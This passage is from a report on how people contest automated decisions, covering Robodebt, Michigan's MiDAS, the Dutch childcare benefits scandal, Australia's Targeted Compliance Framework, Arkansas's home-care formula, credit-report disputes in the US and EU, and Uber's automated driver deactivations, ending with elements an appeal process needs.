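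When the government closed almost 200,000 outstanding reviews in October 2022, 73,000 of the people concerned had never heard that they were under review, The New Daily (2023) reported. Some people could not respond to the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The agency was supposed to exclude or help vulnerable recipients, but the vulnerability markers on their files often lapsed.

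People who reached the independent tribunal often did well. The royal commission that later investigated the scheme counted 431 decisions (79%) in which the tribunal was not satisfied with a debt based on averaging, and 114 in which it accepted averaging. But these 545 decisions amount to only about one for every 800 people with a debt. More people complained than this ratio suggests, because some took their objections only to the agency.

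Claimants' successful appeals did not help other people in the same position. The Canberra Times reports that Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, ruled five times in 2017 that the scheme's averaging was unlawful. The department neither followed his reasoning in other cases nor appealed his rulings. An appeal would have moved the dispute from private hearings with unpublished decisions to a level where decisions were public. The department could therefore keep losing cases without other claimants finding out.

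The department's own staff also did not reliably learn from the rulings. The head of its appeals branch told the commission that she had not read a key decision, and that even a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year.

The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, 32 months after Carney's first ruling. Victoria Legal Aid had already challenged one such debt in the Federal Court, which declared it unlawful later that month. An earlier legal aid case had ended without a ruling after the government cancelled the claimant's debt. The government agreed to a class action settlement worth A$1.2 billion in 2020 and reduced all debts based on averaging to zero.

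### MiDAS: fraud findings by default

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which looked for mismatches between claimants' reports and employers' records. When it found one, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant didn't answer in time, the system could make a finding of fraud without any human involvement.

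The claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court case, alleged that the system spread a person's earnings evenly over several weeks, much as Robodebt did, and inferred fraud if the person had reported no income for some of those weeks. The state could demand a penalty of up to four times the overpayment and collect it from wages and tax refunds.

Notifying claimants was the weakest step. The state sent many questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended. Claimants had about 10 days to answer and 30 days to appeal a finding, so some learned of the accusation only when the state took their money, and a count of appeals would not have included them.

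The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in August 2015, after claimants and their lawyers had sued in federal court. It later agreed to re-examine old cases, including those no one had appealed. In August 2017 it reported that 85% of the 40,195 fully automated findings (about 34,000) were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 findings with some human involvement. Some human involvement therefore did not guarantee accuracy. The gap between the two error rates does not measure how much the humans helped, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of case.

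People who wanted compensation had to fight for longer. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2022, seven years after it stopped the automatic findings.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: the courts upheld the harsh rule

In the Netherlands, parents could appeal decisions about their childcare benefits and still lose, because the courts accepted the rule that was ruining them financially. The tax office paid parents an advance towards childcare costs and later checked whether they qualified. From 2013 it used a machine-learning model to give applications a risk score, and staff examined those with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that staff were not told why the model had selected a file, so they could not explain the selection to the parent.

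The model selected files for checking but did not decide what parents owed. Investigators also targeted whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency. Once a case was open, officials applied a strict rule that could make parents repay the whole year's benefit if they could not prove a small part of the costs. For example, a parent who had received €10,000 and could not document a payment of €300 might owe all of it back.

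Parents could file an objection with the tax office and then go to court. But for years, until October 2019, the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, held that the law required full repayment. Even a parent who received clear notice, appealed on time and appeared before an independent judge could still have to repay the full amount.

In 2014 the tax office stopped payments to 232 families, and it then took far too long to resolve their objections. The national ombudsman criticised the families' treatment in 2017. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry blamed ministers, officials, legislators and judges, and the government resigned the following month. It offered €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and tens of thousands have since been recognised.

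### The Targeted Compliance Framework: a missing human decision

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF), introduced in 2018, penalises job seekers who miss appointments, job searches or other required activities. Its software follows fixed rules, which the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes:

- A missed requirement without a valid reason can earn a demerit. For most people, the decision lies with an employment service provider, a contractor that also helps them look for work.
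- After three demerits, the provider checks whether the person can meet their requirements. After five, Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, checks again. If it decides they can, they enter the "Penalty Zone".
- In that zone, the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs one week's payment and the second costs two. The third cancels the payment, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again.

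At the third failure, an official decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official recorded that the person had none, the computer cancelled the payment. This matched the law until April 2022, when Parliament changed "must" to "may". Officials then also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate. It might not be, for instance, if someone missed a morning appointment but came that afternoon.

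The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which runs the framework, assumed that the change would not affect existing practice, so nobody altered the software. Officials continued to decide whether there was an excuse, and the computer then cancelled payments before anyone had made the second decision. Officials were involved in the process but could not use the discretion Parliament had given them.

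Between April 2022 and July 2024, this error led to 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people. Outside lawyers discovered it in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. The department then took almost ten months to pause the cancellations.

The people affected could hardly have found the error themselves. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) examined the standard cancellation letter, which said only that the person had no reasonable excuse. Information about review appeared in small print at the end. The letter stated that it was notice of a decision under social security law, but didn't explain that this meant the recipient could go to a tribunal.

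At earlier steps, job seekers could not appeal Services Australia's assessment that they were capable of meeting their requirements, even though it moved them into the Penalty Zone. They also could not seek review of the demerits that led to the assessment. DEWR could not tell the ombudsman how many provider decisions job seekers had challenged, so nobody could calculate the share.

Services Australia corrected many mistakes through checks that people did not have to request. Over the same period, it investigated 18,170 alleged failures in the Penalty Zone and rejected 27% of them, or about 4,900, after speaking to the job seeker. Between July and September 2024, it also assessed 3,820 people who were approaching the zone and found that 51% could not meet the requirements their providers had set. It usually reached this finding because the person disclosed something new.

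These conversations reached people who would never have appealed, but they favoured those who could explain their problems to a stranger on the phone. They could also come too late for people already in the Penalty Zone, because the system suspended their payment as soon as the provider recorded a failure, before Services Australia had heard their explanation.

Compensation was slow as well. DEWR first contacted the 964 people in June 2025, more than three years after the earliest unlawful cancellations. By December, 604 had received an average of about A$1,445, roughly four weeks' payment at the lowest standard rate. Anyone who had also borrowed money or paid late fees had to make a separate claim.

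DEWR declined to recommend immediate compensation for 313 people because it believed a lawful decision would also have cancelled their payments, or because it lacked evidence of harm. It invited them to send more information, and 54 (17%) did. The ombudsman considered it unfair to ask people for old records to fix the government's own mistake. Of those with unlawful cancellations, 46% were First Nations people, compared with an average of 16% of people using the service.

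### The restart in 2026

The ombudsman confirmed that the narrower rule affected 964 people, but the full group may be much larger. A separate TCF rule cancels payments when someone whose payment is suspended does not "reconnect" with employment services within four weeks. Economic Justice Australia, an advocacy network of community legal centres, estimates that about 310,000 people had payments cancelled illegally. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, puts cancellations at more than 80,000 in one year before the pause.

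These cancellations resumed on 26 October 2026, along with suspensions for people who refuse work, according to DEWR. The other paused penalties should return in early 2027. In Duggan's *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, published in August, the department's secretary said penalties would resume only once he was satisfied that the software and the decisions complied with the law. The government has also promised human involvement in key decisions.

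The Antipoverty Centre and four other organisations opposed the restart. They said people routinely waited more than three hours on the department's helpline for help with unfair penalties. They also pointed out that automated suspensions had continued throughout the pause, so claimants had never been free of the system.

In 2022, Parliament required DEWR's secretary to establish a Digital Protections Framework covering fairness, transparency and accessibility. The secretary deferred it after the Robodebt inquiry so that it would fit the government's wider plans for automated decisions. The framework was still a draft after a public consultation in September 2026.

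In October 2026, DEWR began inviting people to claim compensation for the wider group of cancellations. It is using its own data to find those most likely to qualify, which should help people who never knew the decision was wrong, but they still have to apply. Where DEWR's records show an unlawful cancellation and the amount withheld, it could repay that amount first and ask only about additional losses.

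### Arkansas: a formula that lawyers could examine

Until January 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their judgement to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received under Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes. After that, nurses entered answers to a long questionnaire, and a fixed formula placed each person in a group with a set number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32.

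People could appeal, but an appeal did little if the reviewer only confirmed that the formula had produced the figure. Legal Aid of Arkansas noticed the pattern because many people called about similar cuts. It first sued in federal court, which found in 2016 that the state had not adequately explained the cuts. It then challenged the formula itself in state court.

The litigation gave the lawyers access to the formula and let them question the people responsible for it. They learned that the software had miscounted some cases of cerebral palsy, reducing many people's hours, and that it did not properly account for diabetes. Even if Dobbs had described her needs perfectly at an individual hearing, she might not have discovered a coding error.

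In 2017, while the case continued, the judge temporarily stopped the state from using the formula on the people who had sued. In May 2018 he barred its use for everyone, because the state had not given the public proper notice and a chance to comment before adopting it. The ruling therefore did not establish a general ban on using algorithms to set care hours. The state introduced a different assessment tool in 2019.

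Legal aid connected the individual complaints, access to the formula exposed errors that claimants could not see, and the final order protected people who had never complained. The order probably mattered most. Robodebt claimants also had capable lawyers and favourable rulings, but after each ruling the government could cancel that person's debt and keep using the rule on everyone else.

### Fixed rules and machine learning

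Of these systems, only the Dutch risk model is known to have used machine learning in the decisions at issue. The others mainly applied fixed rules that people had written.

| System | How it worked | In use | What ended or changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Fixed rule for averaging income | 2015 to November 2019 | Legal aid test case and public criticism |
| MiDAS fraud findings | Fixed rules, with fraud found by default | October 2013 to August 2015 | Federal lawsuit and official scrutiny |
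| Dutch childcare benefits | Machine learning chose files; officials applied a strict repayment rule | Model from 2013; strict rule until October 2019 | Pressure from parents, politicians and journalists; a change in case law |
| TCF unlawful cancellations | Official's finding, then automatic cancellation | April 2022 to July 2024 | Advice from outside lawyers |
| Arkansas home-care formula | Nurse's answers, then a fixed formula | January 2016 to May 2018 | Court order |

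The formula challenged in Arkansas lasted 28 months, about as long as the unlawful TCF cancellations. But in Arkansas, some people had protection before the formula ended, and the final result did not depend on each person appealing.

People assessed by a machine-learning system would also face problems with notice, deadlines and lost income, because these do not depend on the technology. But fixed rules are easier to challenge once someone has seen them. A Robodebt claimant could expose the flaw with one year's payslips and simple arithmetic. A person given a high risk score by a machine-learning system may see every input and still be unable to tell why the score was high. Finding discrimination would usually require comparing many people's scores, as in hiring.

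The Dutch case also shows that an appeal against the final decision may not reveal the model's effect. Suppose a model sends twice as many foreign parents as Dutch parents for checking, and both groups make paperwork errors at the same rate. Officials will then find twice as many errors among the foreign parents, even if they check every file the same way. An appeal can establish whether a parent made an error, but not why the office checked that parent and not others.

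### Designing a benefits system that people can challenge

Government systems could be easier to contest if agencies planned for this before buying or building them. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) makes 17 recommendations based on a workshop with officials, technology companies, researchers and advocates. The recommendations cover machine learning and simpler automation, including systems that only advise a human. For example, if a loan officer must refuse everyone with a credit score of 580 or less, the score has effectively made the decision.

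The recommendations address several stages of a system's life:

- **Before adoption:** Agencies should tell the public, consult the people who will be affected, and consider not automating. They should involve legal and technical experts, start with low-risk projects, and keep a way to abandon a system that people cannot challenge effectively.
- **Testing:** Developers should try out the appeal process with real cases and with the staff and claimants who will use it. It must work for people with different languages, education and incomes. Nobody in a trial should end up worse off than under the old system.
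- **Individual decisions:** People should learn that a system was involved, how it reached the decision, and what they must show to contest it. The agency must be able to reproduce the result from the same inputs. A reviewer must also consider evidence that is relevant under the law even if the software ignores it.
- **Contracts and funding:** Agencies should require contractors to make systems contestable and should not let them hide behind trade secrets. Federal officials should require the same of states that run federal programmes, and of private companies whose scores the government uses.
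- **Staff:** Governments should train officials and appeal judges, share lessons between agencies, and support further research.

Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* reports that one workshop participant, who has severe physical disabilities, struggled to challenge Idaho's Medicaid agency after it automated its assessment of her needs. The rule about evidence would help in a case like hers. If the law promises the care someone needs, they should be able to prove a need the questionnaire didn't cover.

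Landau and colleagues recommend these measures based on expert judgment and report no trial of them. They wanted the US government to make contestability standards binding by building on a 2023 executive order, but the new administration revoked that order in January 2025. Their recommendations would not have been enough to help the Dutch parents, whose main problem was the law that reviewers applied.

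The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) addressed more directly what should happen after someone wins an appeal. It recommended that the tribunal publish important first-level decisions and that the agency bring them to senior officials' attention. It also recommended that the agency stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly allows collection. That would reduce the harm people suffer while waiting, even if the appeal took just as long. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle.

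Landau and colleagues also advise agencies to monitor how often people challenge decisions, because a high rate may reveal a flaw. A low rate is much harder to interpret, because people may not know they have anything to appeal, as happened to people MiDAS accused. As with Medicare Advantage denials, an agency would need to check a random sample of unchallenged decisions as well.

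## Can borrowers avoid or dispute an automated credit decision?

Unlike a benefit claimant, who has only one state to turn to, a borrower can try another lender. However, the next lender will often consult the same credit file. Americans can dispute errors in that file, but the lender does not have to reconsider the application afterwards. In the European Union, two court rulings have made it easier to find out how a company calculated a score. People who avoid credit scoring altogether usually find it harder to borrow.

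### From payment record to refusal

Several organisations contribute to a typical credit decision. Banks, card issuers, student-loan companies and debt collectors, which US law calls *furnishers*, report what people owe and whether they pay on time. A *credit bureau* combines these reports into a file on each person. The three largest US bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, each hold files on most adults. Software reduces the file to *attributes*, such as whether the person has ever been 60 days late on a credit card. A scoring model uses the attributes to calculate a score that estimates how likely the person is to repay. The lender then applies its own rules to the score and to other details, such as income.

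An error can enter at any of these points:

| Stage | Example of an error | What a US borrower can do |
|---|---|---|
| Furnisher's record | A lender reports someone else's debt under the borrower's name | Dispute it with the bureau or the furnisher |
| Bureau's file | The bureau deletes a mortgage that the borrower paid on time | Dispute it with the bureau |
| Score | Software calculates attributes from the wrong date | Little, because the file itself is correct |
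| Lender's decision | The lender mistypes the borrower's income | Ask the lender to reconsider, which federal law does not require |

The scoring error in the table happened at Equifax in 2022, according to *In the Matter of Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* (2025), a settlement order from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer finance. For three weeks, Equifax's software calculated some attributes from a fixed date instead of the current one. This lowered the scores of more than 600,000 people by at least 10 points, and 139,000 of them lost 25 or more. Anyone who checked their file during those weeks could have found every entry correct. Equifax accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

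### What the lender must tell a refused borrower

Two US laws require lenders to tell borrowers more than just that they were refused. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants to the specific main reasons for a refusal. The lender must either state them or explain how to request them, usually within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, the law that job applicants are trying to use against Eightfold, requires lenders to give an *adverse-action notice* when they refuse someone because of information in a credit report. The notice names the bureau that supplied the report and explains the borrower's rights to get a free copy and dispute errors.

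A refused borrower is therefore much more likely than a rejected job applicant to learn that a record contributed to the decision. But the lender may not know whether the information it cites is true. "Late payments", for example, could mean that the borrower paid late or that a bank misreported a payment, and the borrower has to get the file to check.

A borrower who did pay late once but thinks the lender gave this too much weight has nothing to dispute. Paying on time from then on is a form of recourse, because it may improve the next score.

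### One wrong debt and four attempts to remove it

Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, found her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan on her credit report. The news organisation ProPublica (2026) reports that her score fell by roughly 85 points. She believed she could no longer qualify to buy a more accessible home for herself and her disabled father.

Sheppard disputed the debt twice with the credit bureaus. A bureau must pass a dispute to the company that supplied the information within five business days, consider all relevant information from the borrower, and finish investigating within 30 days, or 45 if the borrower sends more evidence during those 30 days. It must delete any disputed entry it can't verify.

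The CFPB's order describes how Equifax typically handled a dispute about a debt:

1. The borrower wrote, phoned or used Equifax's website. The website offered a short list of complaints, which covered less than a quarter of the codes that Equifax used internally.
2. Equifax summarised the dispute in one or two numeric codes, sometimes with a short description. It sent these to the furnisher with any supporting documents, through a system that it owns jointly with three other bureaus.
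3. The furnisher replied with a two-digit code showing whether to keep, change or delete the entry, plus any corrected account details. It could not explain what it had investigated.
4. In the vast majority of cases, Equifax followed the reply without reviewing it, even if the borrower's documents contradicted it.

The company that reported the debt therefore usually decided whether the debt was wrong. Credit disputes have no automatic independent review like the one in Medicare Advantage, so a borrower who loses must complain to a regulator or sue.

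In June 2025 Sheppard complained to the CFPB, and all three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt, without addressing her documents. In December she sent another dispute by certified mail, enclosing a letter in which the loan's account manager confirmed that she was not responsible. TransUnion replied by postcard that it did not believe the request came from her. She sued all three bureaus in January 2026. TransUnion did not comment on her case but told ProPublica that it needs "sufficient documentation and clear instruction from the consumer" to change an entry.

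A borrower who wins a dispute may also have to dispute the same debt again. Equifax blocked a deleted debt from returning only if the new record matched the old one almost exactly, so the debt could reappear after the lender sold it to a collector. If someone disputed the same item more than twice in 90 days, Equifax presumed the later disputes were frivolous unless they contained new information. Equifax could therefore reject a valid dispute as a repeat when a deleted debt kept returning.

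The CFPB concluded that consumers could not reasonably avoid these injuries, which is part of the legal test for an unfair practice described earlier. People cannot predict or prevent errors in their files, and they have no control over a dispute once they submit it. Having a dispute process did not count in Equifax's favour, because the process was faulty. Equifax agreed to pay $15 million, improve its website, and check furnishers' replies for illogical answers.

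### How common errors and corrections are

The most useful study of errors in credit files dates from 2013, when the FTC published results for 1,001 people chosen to resemble the general public. A study associate helped each person examine their reports, 2,968 in all, and encouraged them to dispute any errors that might matter. About one in four found such an error, and four in five of those who filed disputes got some change to a report. Bureaus therefore corrected an error for one in five participants. The corrections changed a score by more than 25 points for about one in 20 participants, and by more than 100 points for one in 250.

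Like the inspector general's audit of Medicare Advantage denials, the FTC study has the advantage of including people who might never have complained. If its one-in-20 figure still held in 2020, about 11 million of the 225 million US adults with a scored credit file would have had errors of that size. Credit reporting may have changed so much since the study that this is only a rough estimate. The four-in-five success rate came from people who had expert help, so borrowers probably do less well alone.

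Tens of millions of people send disputes to the credit bureaus each year, according to *What States Can Do Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* (2026), from the consumer-advocacy group NCLC. Equifax handles about 765,000 disputes a month, or roughly nine million a year. In 2021, TransUnion had 171 workers answering disputes about 38 million items, according to ProPublica. That is more than 220,000 items per worker. TransUnion has since hired more workers but won't say how many.

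Errors may stay on file for a long time before anyone disputes them. *Disputes on Consumer Credit Reports* (Sandler, 2021) studied accounts marked as disputed in a sample of about five million credit records. On average, these accounts had been on file for more than two years before the marker appeared. Some of the errors will have been newer than the accounts, so this average doesn't measure how long the errors lasted.

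In those data, people with low credit scores and people in mostly Black neighbourhoods were more likely to dispute an account. In mostly Black neighbourhoods, 2.8% of car loans had a dispute marker, compared with 0.8% in mostly white ones. The gap narrowed but remained when Sandler compared people of similar age, credit score and neighbourhood income. These borrowers may have more errors in their files. They may also find more of them, because lenders refuse them more often and each refusal brings a notice. If so, borrowers who get a loan at a higher interest rate because of an error may be less likely to discover it.

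Outsiders cannot calculate what share of wrong entries are corrected through disputes, because the credit bureaus do not publish the outcomes of disputes that people send them directly. The public figures cover only complaints to the CFPB, which forwards them to the companies and records the replies.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Credit reporting complaints to the CFPB rose from just over 150,000 in 2019 to about 5.8 million in 2025, when they made up 88% of all complaints it received, according to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026). Meanwhile, two of the three bureaus reported resolving a much smaller share of complaints in the consumer's favour. ProPublica found that Experian's share fell from nearly 20% in 2024 to less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's share roughly halved between the summer of 2025 and October. Equifax, which had just accepted the CFPB's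 order, showed no similar fall.

ProPublica links the declines to the Trump administration's cuts at the CFPB, which froze investigations and dropped a lawsuit against TransUnion in February 2025. Equifax's different record fits that explanation, but three companies are too few to prove it. The bureaus say many complaints are illegitimate, particularly those from credit-repair firms, which charge people to challenge negative entries that may be accurate. TransUnion says it now sends poorly documented complaints from third parties to another internal channel.

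The CFPB says the three bureaus together reported corrections or similar relief for 2.1 million complaints in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. That is an increase of about 60%, but total complaints to the agency more than doubled, so the share that ended in relief probably fell. The agency also says that companies had used the reporting categories differently, and it has issued new instructions. Some of the apparent change at Experian or TransUnion could therefore come from how they label their replies.

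In 2026 the CFPB began warning people to dispute an error with the credit bureau before complaining to the agency. It is considering letting bureaus return complaints from people who have not done so. This could reduce duplicate work, but consumers and bureaus often disagree about whether a dispute took place. In complaints covered by the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), about 90% of people said they had already tried to fix the problem with the bureau. Equifax confirmed this for about 37% of complaints and TransUnion for about 30%, while Experian's figure was at least as high as the consumers' own. If a bureau could return every complaint for which it found no earlier dispute, keeping poor records would leave it with fewer complaints to answer.

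Borrowers also lost a protection that would not have required them to file a dispute. In January 2025 the CFPB issued a rule to keep medical debts out of most lending decisions. Industry groups sued, and the agency, under new leadership, joined them in asking a federal court in Texas to cancel the rule. The court did so in July 2025. According to *Fair Credit Reporting Act Regulatory Update* (2026), the court found that the rule conflicted with the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which allows certain uses of coded medical information. People with a wrong medical bill in their credit file must still find it and dispute it themselves.

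### When a score counts as the decision in Europe

In Europe, a borrower can sometimes challenge the company that calculated the score as well as the lender that used it. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, concerns a German woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit bureau, gave the lender negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it gave her the score and a broad description of its method but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. SCHUFA also argued that its customers made the decisions, much as Workday argues that employers reject job applicants.

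The court held that such a score can itself be a decision under GDPR Article 22, the near-ban on fully automated decisions described earlier, for three reasons:

- "Decision" is a broad enough term to include the calculation of someone's creditworthiness.
- SCHUFA calculated the score automatically from personal data.
- The effect was significant because lenders drew "strongly" on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused consumers with an insufficient score almost every time.

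The court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank would have to explain a calculation it had never seen. Treating the score as a decision makes SCHUFA, which has the information, responsible for explaining it.

A credit bureau can still produce such scores if one of Article 22's exceptions applies, and the Court of Justice left the German court to decide whether German law provided one. The Court of Justice also did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score before the ruling applies. The ruling may not cover a bank that gives the score modest weight alongside income and savings, and a refused borrower, like a New York job applicant, has no easy way to check.

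### What counts as an explanation

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with what a credit-assessment company must explain to the person it rated. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her as a poor risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet sent her information suggesting her credit was very good. Its only explanation was that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

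The court held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company "actually applied" to their data. They must be able to understand which data the company used and how that data led to the result, so that they can contest it. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because most people could not use them.

The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a company might tell a customer that she would have passed with one missed payment on file instead of three. She would then know what to improve if she had missed three payments, or what to dispute in an appeal if she had missed only one.

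Companies cannot refuse to explain a credit decision just by claiming a trade secret. They must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much to disclose. The ruling also prevents Austria from applying a law that generally denied people access to information if disclosure would reveal a business secret.

Both cases show that using these rights can take years. The German borrower complained to her data-protection authority in October 2018, and the Court of Justice ruled more than five years later. The Austrian customer won a final order in October 2019 but was still trying to enforce it when the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025. Their cases may help later borrowers get answers sooner, but neither woman could have waited that long for the loan or the phone.

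A revised EU directive on consumer credit is due to apply from 20 November 2026. When a lender uses automated processing to assess someone's creditworthiness, the borrower can ask the lender for an explanation, give their own view, and request a human review of the decision. These rights are more direct than the right to information from the company that produced the score, and borrowers can use both.

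### The cost of having no score

Americans cannot opt out of having credit bureaus collect and sell their financial data, as ProPublica notes. They can freeze their files so that new lenders cannot see them, but most lenders will not approve an application until the borrower lifts the freeze. The main way to avoid being scored is to borrow so little or so rarely that the bureau lacks enough recent information to produce a score.

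Kambara (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, estimated that 2.7% of US adults, or seven million people, had no credit record in December 2020. Another 9.8% had a record that was too old or contained too little information to be scored. Together, the two groups included about 32 million adults. The report also corrected a widely quoted figure for 2010, cutting the share with no record from 11% to 5.8%. Most of the reclassified people had records but no scores, so the total share without a score fell only slightly, from about 19% to 18.5%.

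These figures do not show how many people avoid scoring by choice. Many people without scores are probably young, new to the country, or no longer using credit. A lender that relies on scores may treat them the same as people who chose to avoid scoring.

The credit bureaus wrongly deleted the record of a mortgage that Kwami Abdul-Bey, an Air Force veteran in Arkansas, had paid for ten years. He told ProPublica that several lenders then refused to refinance his home or car because he did not have enough years of credit. His case shows that deleting a disputed account can hurt a borrower if the account contains a good payment history. The CFPB found that Equifax sometimes missed its deadline and deleted disputed accounts even when the furnisher had confirmed them.

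Other borrowers without a score can get credit but pay more for it. Suppose, for illustration, that a lender offers a five-year car loan of $25,000 at 7% to someone with a good score and at 12% to someone with none. The monthly payments would be about $495 and $556, so the borrower without a score would pay almost $3,700 more over five years. Staying out of the scoring system can therefore be expensive, even for someone who would repay every instalment.

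The best alternative is *manual underwriting*, in which a person assesses the application instead of relying on a score. It is most established in mortgages. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures home loans, lets lenders consider records such as rent and utility payments for borrowers without a score. Lenders choose whether to offer manual underwriting, and it takes more staff time, so it is unclear how many of the 32 million could get it. It makes less financial sense for small loans and credit cards, where an hour of an underwriter's time could cost more than the lender expects to earn.

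Manual underwriting usually leaves a borrower within the credit-reporting system, because the underwriter will still read any existing credit file. But it can limit the damage from an error in that file. An underwriter with enough discretion could read the letter from Sheppard's loan manager and disregard the $240,000 debt, even if the bureaus never removed it.

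## What lets an appeal correct a mistake?

An appeal corrects a mistake when the affected person learns of the decision in time, can find out what was wrong with it, and reaches a reviewer who is able and willing to change it. Organisations often provide only some of these. For example, many explain how to get a better result next time without showing people that the first result was wrong.

### Uber's automatic deactivations

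In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software block drivers' accounts. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, reports that the software temporarily deactivated drivers it flagged for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently deactivated those with low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found no human involvement in these decisions, which stopped drivers from earning through Uber. It concluded that Uber had broken the GDPR's near-ban on fully automated decisions.

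The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The violations took place between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has since stopped them. Uber has appealed against the fine, and no court has given a final ruling.

Uber says that its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute suspensions. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company also said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. Uber called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, citing 126 drivers it deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes other years and all drivers suspended on suspicion of fraud.

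The dispute is partly about whether a human approved the permanent deactivations and partly about timing. A driver can dispute a suspension only after losing access to work. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that a human should have looked at the decisions first. On that view, a good appeal process would not have made the automatic deactivations lawful.

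### From notice to remedy

*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises a procedure by Lyons and colleagues for contesting an AI system's decision. After the decision, the person receives notice of it and of the right to contest it, along with an explanation. They then need a way to lodge an objection, which starts a review. To correct the mistake in practice, they also need access to the data, enough time and help, protection while they wait, and a remedy if they win.

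Suppose a ride-hailing driver takes a detour around a closed road, and the company's software mistakes this for an attempt to inflate the fare and blocks the driver's account. Without a notice, the driver may think the app is broken and miss the appeal deadline while waiting for a fix. The notice also has to mention the right to a review. PPC Land reports that in a survey by the Dutch authority, nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions.

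The driver then needs reasons. If the company gives only "suspected fraud", the driver can only reply that they are honest. If it identifies the trip and says that the route was four kilometres too long, the driver can explain that a road was closed.

With access to the data, the driver can check whether the stated reason is true. The company's location records might show that the detour was only one kilometre, or its map might show the closed road as open. A reviewer who looks at the same faulty map without hearing from the driver will probably repeat the mistake.

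Gathering proof takes time. If the driver has two days to respond and the city takes a week to confirm the closure, the appeal may fail even though the driver is right. Some people also need a translator, a lawyer or a union representative to identify the evidence that matters.

If the account stays blocked during the review, a driver who earns €600 a week and waits three weeks loses €1,800 even if the appeal succeeds. The company could instead withhold the disputed part of the fare and leave the account open. Immediate suspension is easier to justify when passengers may be in danger, but the company then has more reason to finish the review quickly.

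The reviewer must be able to reopen the account. A customer-service agent who agrees with the driver but can only forward the complaint has not reviewed the decision. According to PPC Land, the Dutch authority's draft guidance of March 2025 also requires reviewers to overrule the system when a case calls for it.

Finally, the driver needs a remedy that covers the consequences of the mistake. Reopening the account does not replace the lost earnings, and if the fraud flag stays on file, the next detour may trigger another suspension. The company should also correct the map so that other drivers do not have to appeal. A regulator's fine does not compensate drivers. Sterling reports that the Swiss digital-rights group PersonalData.io, which helped the French drivers obtain data about the decisions, is preparing a class action seeking compensation from Uber.

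The law can specify these steps or leave them open. The legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban distinguish a *contestation rule*, which sets details such as deadlines in advance, from a *contestation standard*, which grants a right to contest and leaves the details to others. GDPR Article 22 is close to a standard. US credit law is closer to a rule because it sets a 30-day deadline for investigating a dispute. Equifax could still meet that deadline without properly considering a borrower's documents.

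Kaminski and Urban also distinguish laws that provide only a procedure from laws that give people specific grounds for winning. The grounds matter when the system has correctly applied a bad policy. Dutch parents, for example, could contest their childcare debts, but for years the courts upheld the repayment rule.

### What reasons must contain

An explanation of how a system reached its result may not give anyone a reason to accept that result. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explanations from *justifications*, which show that a decision was appropriate under some rule or norm. Telling the driver "your fraud score was 0.83 because of your route length" is an explanation, while "you took an unnecessary detour on 4 March, which our terms prohibit" is a justification. The driver can dispute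 both the detour and the reading of the terms.

To support an appeal, the reasons should therefore cover:

- the decision, the rule behind it, and any threshold the person failed to meet;
- the facts about the person that affected the result, with their values and sources;
- what the software did and what, if anything, a human decided;
- how those facts led to the result, in terms the person can follow;
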